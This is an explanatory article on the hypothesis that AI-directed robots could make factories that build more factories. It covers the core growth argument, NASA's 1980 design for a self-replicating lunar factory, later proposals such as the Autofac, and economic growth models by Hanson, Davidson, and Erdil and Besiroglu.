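# The industrial explosion hypothesis: robots that build robot factories

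## The argument and the assumptions it needs

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which the output of physical goods (machines, buildings, vehicles, power plants and their materials) grows many times faster than today, because automated factories can make the robots and additional factories they need to expand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion". The name is recent, but the idea is older. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a lunar factory that would build copies of itself, and in 2001 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines could replace every worker.

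The argument has five steps.

1. AI becomes able to do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost. Most of this literature calls such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
2. AI directs robots and other machines: arms on factory floors, excavators, cranes, trucks.
3. Those machines do every task that goes into making machines, from digging ore to fitting out a new factory.
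4. The owners put much of the output back into more machines instead of consuming it.
5. The number of human workers then stops limiting growth. The pace depends on how quickly the machines can produce a second set of themselves.

The move from the first step to the second assumes that cognitive work already requires the skills needed for physical work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. On this view, such a system can do manual work once it is given motors and grippers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does not think the first step has happened; in August 2026 he judged that current systems were not close to AGI.

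Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a shorter version of the same argument in *The Gentle Singularity*. He imagines that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that these robots then run the whole supply chain, including mines and trucks, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

### Why factories do not multiply today

A machine shop with fifty lathes and fifty machinists could spend its profits on fifty more lathes, but without fifty more machinists, most of the new lathes would stand idle. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), puts the elasticity between labour and capital today at no more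 than one. Output can be invested in more capital but not in more labour. Rich economies have therefore grown mainly by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

Binder argues that extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Official figures fit this. Private investment in the United States ran at an annual rate of $5,634 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series. The bureau's *Net domestic investment* series, which subtracts the loss of value in existing capital, stood at $1,248 billion, so nearly four-fifths of the spending only offset that loss. Gross private investment was 17.7% of GDP in 2025, according to the bureau's *Shares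 of gross domestic product* series, so net investment comes to roughly 4% of GDP.

These numbers are only a rough guide to machinery, since they also cover housing and software, and part of the loss of value comes from obsolescence rather than physical wear. They do not prove Binder's explanation, because a population that preferred to consume would produce the same split. But the explanation does account for why investors with money to spare do not build a second copy of every profitable factory, and it implies that they would do so only if workers could be manufactured too.

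If that happened, growth would not need new inventions. Standard growth theory attributes long-run growth to new ideas because it assumes that factories cannot produce workers. Binder argues that without this assumption, an economy can grow with the technology it already has.

### What reproduces itself

Proponents of the hypothesis have in mind a system of machines that reproduces collectively, not a humanoid robot that assembles its twin. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an array of machines in a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the array as a whole can reproduce, and Davidson and Hadshar think it unlikely that any individual robot could replicate itself. Many of the machines would look nothing like a person.

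Building robots requires a long chain of other production. The technical companion to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) sets out that steel needs iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery needs steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory needs concrete, steel and machinery. MacAskill and Moorhouse add power plants and the chips that run the controlling AI. So a fast robot assembly line by itself shows little about how fast the whole chain can grow. If the line doubles its output while the mills, mines and power stations stay the same size, it soon runs short of parts and electricity.

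Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a test of whether such a network is complete. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asked in January 2026 when AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could go on making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. The test depends on deployment as well as ability. A network would fail if people still ran its power plants, even if AI were capable of running them. The test is also stricter than an industrial explosion requires, because output could grow very fast even if the network still needed some human workers.

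### Doubling times, physical output and GDP

Writers on the subject switch between growth rates and doubling times. A quantity growing continuously at rate g per year multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, and it doubles when e^(gt) = 2. The doubling time is therefore ln(2)/g, or about 0.69/g years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and grows by about 35% over a decade. At a rate of 0.69 per year, it doubles in one year and grows roughly a thousandfold over a decade.

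It matters which quantity is doubling. The stock of robots, the number made each year and total physical output can have different doubling times, and early in a build-out they almost certainly would. For example, a country with ten thousand humanoid robots can double their number in a year and hardly change its output, because the robots are such a small part of its industry.

Physical output also differs from gross domestic product (GDP). Physical output is measured in units such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, trucks or square metres of factory floor, while GDP is the value of final goods and services at market prices. To calculate inflation-adjusted growth in GDP, statisticians weight each sector's growth roughly by its share of spending. If machines made goods so cheaply that goods fell to 5% of all spending, doubling the output of goods in one year would add only a few per cent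 to measured GDP. This effect is part of Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth, such as personal services, take up a rising share of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of American farming, which has shrunk to less than 1% of GDP because of huge productivity gains.

Binder therefore does not convert his results into GDP. He argues that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. This is reasonable, and it means that a forecast of modest GDP growth does not refute an industrial explosion. However, doubling physical output would not necessarily make people twice as well off, especially if the new output is machine tools. Economists usually reserve the term "explosive growth" for growth in gross world product above 30% a year, so predicting explosive growth in that sense requires a separate argument about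 GDP.

### Three claims

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims: that the loop can close, that growth is then fast, and that growth then accelerates. A small model that Trammell and Korinek use keeps them apart. Let K be the stock of machines, A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s the share of output that goes back into machines, and d the share of machines that wears out each year. The stock then changes each year by

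sAK − dK,

and its growth rate is sA − d. Human labour does not appear in the formula. Leaving it out is the first claim, that the loop can close, and whether anyone may leave it out is a question about robots and tasks.

Full automation does not by itself imply rapid growth. The growth rate also depends on how many machines each machine can build, how much output is reinvested and how quickly machines wear out. Suppose that owners reinvest 80% of output and that a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If a machine can build one machine a year, the growth rate is 0.7 and the stock doubles in about a year. If it can build only a fifth of a machine, the rate is 0.06 and doubling takes more than eleven years. At a tenth of a machine, the stock shrinks even though no humans are needed for production. The case for rapid growth therefore has to rest on evidence such as the American industry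 accounts that Binder used to estimate that physical output would double in about a year.

While A stays fixed, the economy grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. For growth to accelerate, A must rise, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Similarly, according to the Forethought note, the growth rate of robots doubles if they become twice as easy to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to accelerate because a doubled industrial base would also run twice as many AIs, and if those AIs improve efficiency at all, output more than doubles.

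Scarce land or minerals could weaken this argument. In a version of the Trammell and Korinek model where production always needs some fixed natural resource, growth is exponential but doesn't accelerate as technology improves, and it eventually levels off if technology stops improving. However, they put the share of natural resources in the economy below 5% and expect no hard limit in the foreseeable future.

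A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two, or accept the first two and stay agnostic about the third. Binder's own case is close to the second position. The separation between the claims also matters for his reply to other economists, most of whom expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *Part 1* treats that forecast as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, "a claim about technology rather than economics". This reply works only if his estimate of the machines' speed is sound and the owners reinvest, because an economist who doubted either could accept full automation and still forecast slow growth.

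### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities, caused by AI improving AI. Its feedback loop runs through software and research, while the industrial loop runs through mines, factories and construction sites. According to a Forethought note, presented as rough work, the industrial explosion will probably start later and at first go more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. Scaling up also takes longer. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies of it at once, but a company that has perfected a humanoid robot would need years to produce millions.

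An industrial explosion and an intelligence explosion don't logically require each other. Binder assumes that AI stays at about human level and still gets rapid industrial growth. In practice, each would probably speed up the other. Better AI would run factories more efficiently, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and operate chip factories, the extra chips train better AI, and that AI designs better robots.

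### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that machines under AI control can do physical work as well as people can, at a bearable cost. Binder's best evidence is remote control. Operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines, which suggests that the machines lacked only a good enough controller. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He stresses the human hand's dense sense of touch and the cost of repairs, arguing that a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is no substitute for a worker. Cotra thinks poor "brains" hold humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. The record of remote control supports her and Binder on what machines can do, but it provides little evidence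 against Lee's point about durability.

The argument also assumes complete automation, because robots that can do most tasks are not enough if production needs all of them. Economists call the tasks that stay slow or unautomated weak links, and Jones and Tonetti have used American data to argue that they limit how much growth better machines can bring. Binder thinks this limit still leaves room for a lot of growth. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. This assumes that workers are interchangeable and mobile, but Lee gives examples where they are not. A mine in Chile needs a person at that mine, and a chip plant depends on specialists who know how one particular machine malfunctions and may never have written it down. Cotra replies that companies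 would have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

The argument also depends on how quickly robots and factories can be built. Proponents often calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour does so in a thousand hours, or six weeks. This payback time, calculated at today's prices, does not show that the robot population could double in six weeks, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the use of an existing factory. Repeated doubling would require doubling the factories too, which the Forethought note counts as a strong reason to expect slower growth than the payback time suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to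 three years, excluding time for permits.

The last assumption is that people will be willing to reinvest what the factories produce. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double in two years if they made only more automated factories. With three-quarters of them doing so, doubling would take about two and a half years. Binder expects high reinvestment because countries and companies that consumed their output would fall behind rivals that reinvested it. One commenter on *Part 1* doubted that there would be customers for so much output, and asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that an arms race can absorb unlimited output. The first commenter agreed that this was possible, but did not see it as the normal extension of today's economy.

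## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing automata that answered an old objection to self-copying machines. The objection was that they are impossible in principle, because such a machine needs a description of itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. This theory is separate from the model of economic growth used in Binder's calculation from US industry accounts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes two of von Neumann's models of self-reproduction.

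In von Neumann's kinematic model, a machine with an arm moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It reads from a tape which part it needs next, tests each part it picks up, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together. Once the new machine's body is complete, the old machine copies its tape into it and switches it on. The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as symbols to copy, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. Von Neumann worked out this model only informally, but he rigorously developed a second one, a grid of cells that can each take one of 29 states, in which a pattern of cells builds a duplicate of itself elsewhere.

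This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show how to build a self-replicating factory. The grid contains no materials, and the machine in the sea of parts gets its components ready-made. A real factory would have to make its components from rock, and the NASA team tried to work out how.

### The seed and its parts

The team met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 and produced two designs. In one, each factory builds complete copies of itself nearby. The other, for which the team made more detailed estimates, starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and grows outward as a disc.

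Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Other robots would set up the factory on this floor as a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry it to the chemical plant, which would use hydrogen fluoride to extract metals and other elements. The fabrication plant would cast parts from basalt, iron and aluminium, and use lasers to finish those that needed greater precision. Assembly robots would build the parts into new machines, which mobile robots would install at the edge of the disc.

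| Part of the seed | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20.4 |
| Assembly, warehouse and transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The estimates for parts fabrication range from the weight of two people to that of a loaded lorry, which shows how rough these figures are. Freitas and Gilbreath also list 3 tonnes for making electronics, but they put it in brackets and leave it out of their lower total.

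### One year per copy

The team adopted a replication time of one year as a "strawman", or trial value, rather than deriving it. They chose a mass of 100 tonnes for the factory, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. They then estimated that producing 100 tonnes of the factory's own components in a year would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery. Because this range includes 100 tonnes, they considered feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated". The same range implies that the factory would need between about 8 and 17 months to produce its own mass.

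Other designs of the period had very different replication times. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-ton lunar installation whose machine shop would duplicate the plant in 90 days. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a time of almost 54 years for a 443-ton replicating space probe that Freitas had designed. Because these estimates differ so widely, the one-year figure is best read as a design target.

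The team's growth projections depend on how the factories divide the work. If each factory builds one copy of itself a year, after an initial year of setup, there are 512 factories after ten years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time. A hundred factories then finish the next one in a hundredth of a year, and it starts contributing at once. The number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2, which corresponds to a rate of 1 per year instead of 0.69 in the growth formula. After ten years there are 12,367 factories, producing 1.2 million tonnes a year.

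In the report's faster case, the factories would produce about 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, which the team compared to the entire industrial output of humanity. With ordinary doubling, they would produce 13 million tonnes a year by then. These are working years, and the team's table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. Reaching 4 billion tonnes a year would therefore take 36 calendar years, and each ordinary doubling would take two.

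### Closure

A system has closure if it can supply everything it needs to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide this into three requirements. Closure of matter means the system can obtain every material and make every part. Closure of energy means it can generate enough power, in the right form, for that work; in the lunar design, the growing solar canopy supplies about 1.7 megawatts per seed. Closure of information means it can control the whole process without outside direction.

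The team judged the information requirement mostly by the size of the computer. They estimated that describing the seed would take 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, and thought that existing or foreseeable computers could handle it. A cheap memory card now holds more than that. A count of bits does not measure the harder problem of writing software that can cope when a part jams or a tool breaks. The report does mention that people on Earth could avoid this problem by operating the machines by remote control, and the factory would still reproduce physically.

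For matter, the team calculated whether lunar soil holds enough of each chemical element. The number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2% iron, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the same machinery were just 1% copper, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram, and the iron would come as a by-product.

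The team ran this calculation for three lists of materials. Machinery made from the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the mid-1970s would require 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A list of 28 elements reduced this to 1,631 kilograms, and the team's own 18-element design reduced it to 45. In all three cases, however, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil were enough to supply more than 90% of the mass. Most of the soil was needed only for the last few per cent, so the team suggested that importing 5–10% of the mass from Earth might be cheaper.

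This was an estimate of closure in elements, which is easier to achieve than closure in parts, since a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make a chip. The team argued that parts closure was possible because any set of machines has a finite number of parts, which a smaller number of machines can make. But the industrial economy that proves the point is enormous and staffed by human workers. Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. They cite preliminary studies that put closure at 90–96%, but for space factories that would make other products rather than copies of themselves.

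### The last 5%

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95% of its own mass. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of imports, so each doubling of the number of factories takes twice the imports of the last. Going from one factory to two takes 5 tonnes, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 takes 5,120 tonnes.

If imports cannot grow as fast as the colony, its growth stops being exponential. With rockets that bring 500 tonnes a year, the colony can add 100 factories a year, whether it already has a thousand or a million. Raising closure to 99% would let the same rockets support 500 new factories a year, so the colony could double a little over two more times before reaching the limit. On Earth, the rest of the economy would supply the imported parts and could keep up for much longer, but eventually the plants that make those parts would have to double as well. Tasks that still need humans in an automated economy,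 which Jones and Tonetti model, limit growth in much the same way.

Measuring imports as a percentage of mass also understates how far the factory is from making all its own parts. Freitas and Gilbreath call the imports "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Designers have the factory import these because they weigh little and are hard to make. Shipping a kilogram of chips to the Moon costs no more than shipping a kilogram of girders, but making the chips there would require a clean plant, very pure chemicals and some of the most precise machinery in existence.

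Each machine added to fill such a gap has parts of its own, some of which the factory may also be unable to make. According to the team, the list of machines converges on a finite set if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part in the system, and grows forever if the average is one or more. They did not measure this average for any actual factory. It seems quite possible that the last 5% of the mass would require more kinds of machines than the other 95%.

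### Two later proposals

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a scheme for self-reproducing machines in a desert. Their colony would consist of solar panels and small specialised robots, called auxons, running on electrified ceramic tracks. Some robots would scrape up topsoil, and others would carry it to furnaces, shape the metal and assemble more robots and panels. Freitas and Merkle report a doubling time of three to six months. Bass's magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, for which he interviewed both physicists, gives six months and a development cost of $1 billion to $100 billion.

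Lackner and Wendt assumed that sunlight would supply all the energy and ordinary soil nearly all the materials. Their process separates the ten most common elements in soil at up to 2,300°C. Avoiding rare elements reduces the amount of digging, as it did in the lunar design.

Bass writes that the system had closure, but Freitas and Merkle saw no demonstration that the colony could supply itself. They accept that the ten elements include every chemical the separation process needs, but they found no account of what the robots, furnaces and chip plant would be made of. They also doubt the separation process, partly because hot hydrogen would leak and might explode.

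If the colony started at the size of a football field, as Bass has it, and doubled every six months, it would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres after ten years. It would take about sixteen years to cover North America, rather than the ten Bass suggests.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) proposes an "Autofac", a metal box one metre on each side that contains robot arms and miniature machine tools, with most of its AI running in a distant data centre. The design does not aim for full closure. The box makes its own metal parts, but it receives steel, lubricant and a "starter pack" of about a kilogram that holds the electronics and other difficult parts.

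To estimate how long a copy would take, Feynman started with an ordinary machine shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel from the price of the machines and treated the remainder as labour, which came to about a year of work for one machinist. A professional machinist he consulted gave a similar figure. Feynman then made three adjustments:

- Shrinking the machines fivefold makes them five times faster, because a tool moving at the same speed has a fifth of the distance to cover.
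- Working without sleep or rest gives another factor of four.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, which is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. At full size it would be six months. Shrinking the machines saves time only while their products are also small, so Feynman would do most of the doubling with tiny machines and build larger ones at the end.

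The five weeks cover only the metalwork. Steel and electricity come from outside. Feynman wants the Autofacs to build their own steel mills and windmills eventually, but he doesn't estimate how long that would take. The starter packs would be a bigger problem. He imagines a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. The packs make up only about 2% of each machine's weight, but the last doubling would require 500 million packs in five weeks, each with its own electronics.

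Commenters on the post raised this too. One thought Feynman had underestimated how much of the total effort goes into the imported parts, and Feynman agreed that they are worth far more per kilogram than the steel. Another objected that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper overall, so an all-steel design would be less efficient than the economy it copies. Feynman replied that he was trying to minimise replication time and would accept some inefficiency as long as the output was worth more than the inputs. When a commenter worried that each generation would be less precise than the last, he answered that machinists had learned by 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, which is a good answer for drill bits but not for camera sensors.

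### What has been built

Nobody has built the lunar factory, an auxon colony or an Autofac. The NASA team proposed starting on Earth with a robot arm that would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts. The duplicate would have to do the same. Next, the arm would make other products as well. It would then have to make every part itself from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore and soil. *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), the study behind the team's other design, laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration.

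Lackner and Wendt told Bass that they hoped to begin designing prototypes within months, but Freitas and Merkle's account of the scheme nine years later mentions no prototypes. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on the lunar concept, still reported only a "few engineering-based efforts" in the field.

Existing self-reproducing machines are about as advanced as the robot arm with its supplied parts. According to Feynman, people have built such machines since the 1950s, but they need complex manufactured components and do nothing especially useful. Supporters of RepRap, a 3D printer, describe it as self-reproducing, although it cannot make its own electronics.

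Ordinary industry has come closer to automating the metalworking stage. Another commenter had worked for a company whose robotic cells machined, cleaned and measured parts, often for six hours or more without help. The company had been trying for over a decade to automate production fully but still needed people on the factory floor.

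## Hanson's 2001 model and growth when machines can replace all workers

Economists use a production function to describe what an economy can make from its inputs. A common one has two inputs, capital K and labour L:

Y = B × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is yearly output and B is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital owners and workers. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only capital raises output by 26%, so output per unit of capital falls by 37%.

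For this reason an economy cannot keep growing just by saving. Suppose that each unit of capital produces half its own value in a year, that people reinvest a quarter of output, and that a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5% per year. As capital accumulates, each unit produces less. Once output per unit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops with capital up 40% and output up only 12%. If people reinvested all output, capital would grow about elevenfold before it stopped, and output would little more than double.

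### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose that a machine worker costs c units of output and can do everything a human worker does. Owners can then add to labour in the same way as they add to their stock of lathes. Let W be the total value of ordinary capital and machine workers together. Owners get the most output by putting a third of W into ordinary capital and two-thirds into machine workers, so that K = W/3 and L = 2W/(3c), ignoring the human workers, who soon make up a tiny part of L. Output is then

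Y = B × (W/3)^(1/3) × (2W/3c)^(2/3) = A × W,

where A = 0.53 × B / c^(2/3).

The two exponents on W add up to one, so output stays proportional to W however large W becomes. This gives the growth rate from Trammell and Korinek's small model, g = sA − d, where s is the reinvestment rate and d is the rate of wear. The derivation also shows that halving the cost of a machine worker raises A by 59%.

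With A = 0.5 and d = 0.1, an economy that reinvests everything grows at 0.40 per year and doubles in 1.7 years. If it reinvests a quarter, it grows at 0.025 per year and doubles in 28 years. The economy with human workers also started out at this slower rate, but now growth no longer fades over time.

### Hanson's version

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson's 2001 paper, presents a more cautious model. He announced the first results in 1998 under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The model's inputs are labour, computers and all other capital. In the model, a machine worker is a computer that can do any human job, and its price falls as fast as that of other computers.

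Hanson gives labour an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and ordinary computers 0.02. These add up to 0.77 instead of 1, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose diminishing returns so that growth would settle at a steady rate. As a result, copying machines cannot sustain growth in his model unless something outside that process keeps improving. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, that the human population grows by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years. He also assumes that capital never wears out and is ready for use as soon as someone orders it.

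The steady growth rate is

g = (a + hn + mp) / (1 − k − m).

Here a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights h, m and k are the exponents on human labour, computers and other capital. The denominator reflects reinvestment, since extra output pays for extra capital and computers, which produce more output.

While machine workers are too expensive to use, the weight on human labour, h, is 0.25 and the weight on computers, m, is 0.02. With these values, the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, with output doubling every 16 years. Once machine workers are cheap enough to use, labour's weight shifts to computers, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. The formula then gives growth of 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months.

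Most of this jump comes from the falling price of computers, which now counts for more than thirteen times as much as before. Reinvestment also amplifies every improvement about twice as strongly. The first three rows of the table below are Hanson's own cases, and the others come from putting different prices into his formula.

| Assumption | Doubling time of output with machine workers |
|---|---|
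| Hanson's main case | 18 months |
| People keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05 | 27 months |
| All exponents 20% higher | Under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 2.8 years |
| Machine workers get only 5% cheaper each year | 5.4 years |
| Computer prices stay constant | 16 years |

The fifth row matters most for an industrial explosion. Hanson mentions that a machine intelligence could do physical work with a well-engineered android body, but he doesn't price the body separately. Motors, gearboxes and steel have never fallen in price nearly as fast as computer chips. If the price of a complete robot worker fell by 5% a year, growth would be about 13% a year, which is very fast by historical standards but well short of annual doubling.

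On the other hand, Hanson assumes severely diminishing returns. His exponents add up to 0.77, as if nearly a quarter of the inputs to production were fixed. If natural resources were the only fixed input, with the 5% share that Trammell and Korinek use, technology growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of 20% a year, even if computer prices did not fall. With Hanson's exponents, it would produce 4.3%.

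Hanson also tried letting technology improve with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. In this version, a tiny shift of jobs to machines, which lowers labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and accelerates without limit. Results this sensitive are a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson used fixed rates of improvement for his main estimates.

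In another version, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, and growth still speeds up. If people's advantage over machines is three times larger in the job at the 75th percentile than in the job at the 25th, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. This assumes that computer prices keep halving every two years and that output per person grows by 22% a year in the meantime.

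Wages rise with output per person as long as computers mostly help people do their jobs. When machines can do the same jobs as people, competition pushes wages down as the price of computers falls. People could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

Hanson defended these growth rates partly by citing his earlier projection based on economic history. Its median forecast was that the world economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one to two years. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and no such switch has happened.

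### Davidson's argument from history

Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought note on the industrial explosion, had addressed the question in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), he argued that AI could restart a feedback loop that operated for most of human history. When people were poor, more output allowed the population to grow. More people had more ideas, and better technology raised output again, so growth sped up over the centuries. The loop broke around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

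If machines can replace workers, extra output can again produce extra labour. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave a 30% probability to explosive growth at some point this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

The historical part of the argument depends on poor data. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that people can reasonably debate how reliable the figures for the distant past are and how well models of gradual acceleration fit them. They also give some weight to accounts that explain growth more by institutions than by population size. But the argument doesn't require the ancient data. It requires only that the number of machine workers can grow with output and that more research produces more technology.

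### What a machine worker could cost

Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research institute Epoch AI, also calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for explosive growth. They leave out technological progress altogether. Their production function gives labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and investment pays for both more AI workers and more ordinary capital. Using figures for the American labour force and capital stock, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

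cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. The odd exponent has a simple origin. Growth in this model is proportional to s divided by the cost to the power of 0.7, so the highest affordable cost rises with s to the power of 1/0.7. If people invested everything, an AI worker could cost $150,000. At 40% the limit is about $40,000, and at 20% it is about $15,000.

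They put the actual cost at about $15,000, their price for enough computing to match the human brain, using an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be enough, which is in line with historical saving rates in Western countries and well below those in Japan, China or Singapore. A delay of a few years between paying for AI workers and having them at work would lower growth only slightly.

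The margin is smaller than it looks, because the $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's work than to the price of a worker. By the review's figures, one chip can run about 1.6 brains' worth of computing, costs $30,000 and uses $30,000 of energy over three years. That comes to $37,500 per AI worker, and at that price people would have to save about 38% of output. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat wear as negligible in the main calculation, but they note that the required saving rate would double if capital lost 30% of its value each year. They consider explosive growth unlikely at current chip prices if the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, a higher estimate from the same source.

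They expected cheaper hardware to help. They thought sufficiently capable AI might take 10 to 20 years to develop. Chip prices for a given performance were halving about every two and a half years, so the cost could fall by a factor of ten or a hundred in that time.

None of these figures includes a robot body, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. They mention that industrial robot systems for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each. Adding that to their $15,000 would raise the required saving rate from 20% to 83%. But a robot that worked day and night could do the work of about four people, which would lower the cost per worker to about $27,000 and the saving rate to about 30%. A robot with an expensive body might therefore meet the condition if it were durable, but not if it spent most of its time idle or in repair. So Lee's point about worn elbow motors matters for growth as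 well as for whether robots can do the work.

Another objection is that demand may not keep up with output. In the past, a larger workforce also meant more consumers. If statisticians do not count what machines consume, GDP can grow explosively only if each person consumes far more, which may be hard without new kinds of products. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output enormously without any new technology.

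They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all tasks, which on their scale means a probability of 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. These numbers are judgements that draw on several models, and the cost calculation alone would not justify them.

### Reproduction and research

Machines that reproduce but do no research give a constant growth rate, which rises only if better technology raises A. Suppose human research raises A by 2% a year in the economy that reinvests everything, where A starts at 0.5 and d is 0.1. After ten years, the growth rate has risen from 0.40 to 0.51, and the doubling time has fallen from 1.7 years to 1.4. Growth can therefore accelerate when only production is automated, as long as people keep improving the machines.

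If machines also do the research, faster growth funds more research, which speeds up growth further. Whether this feedback strengthens or fades depends on the exponent on capital in production, where capital includes machine workers, and on the return to research, which is the percentage by which technology improves in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort. Both reviews use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who put this return at about a third for the American economy. At that rate, a tenfold increase in research effort would roughly double the level of technology.

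Suppose output rises by 1%, and the economy puts 1% more into both capital and research. If the two numbers add up to more than one, output then rises by more than 1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in the model it reaches infinity in a finite time. In practice, some limit that the model omits would have to stop it.

When machines do research but people still do production, capital's exponent stays at about a third, so the sum is about two-thirds and the feedback dies away. When machines do both, the exponent rises to one, and any positive return to research makes growth hyperbolic. A fixed supply of natural resources with a 5% share would lower the exponent only to 0.95, leaving the sum well above one.

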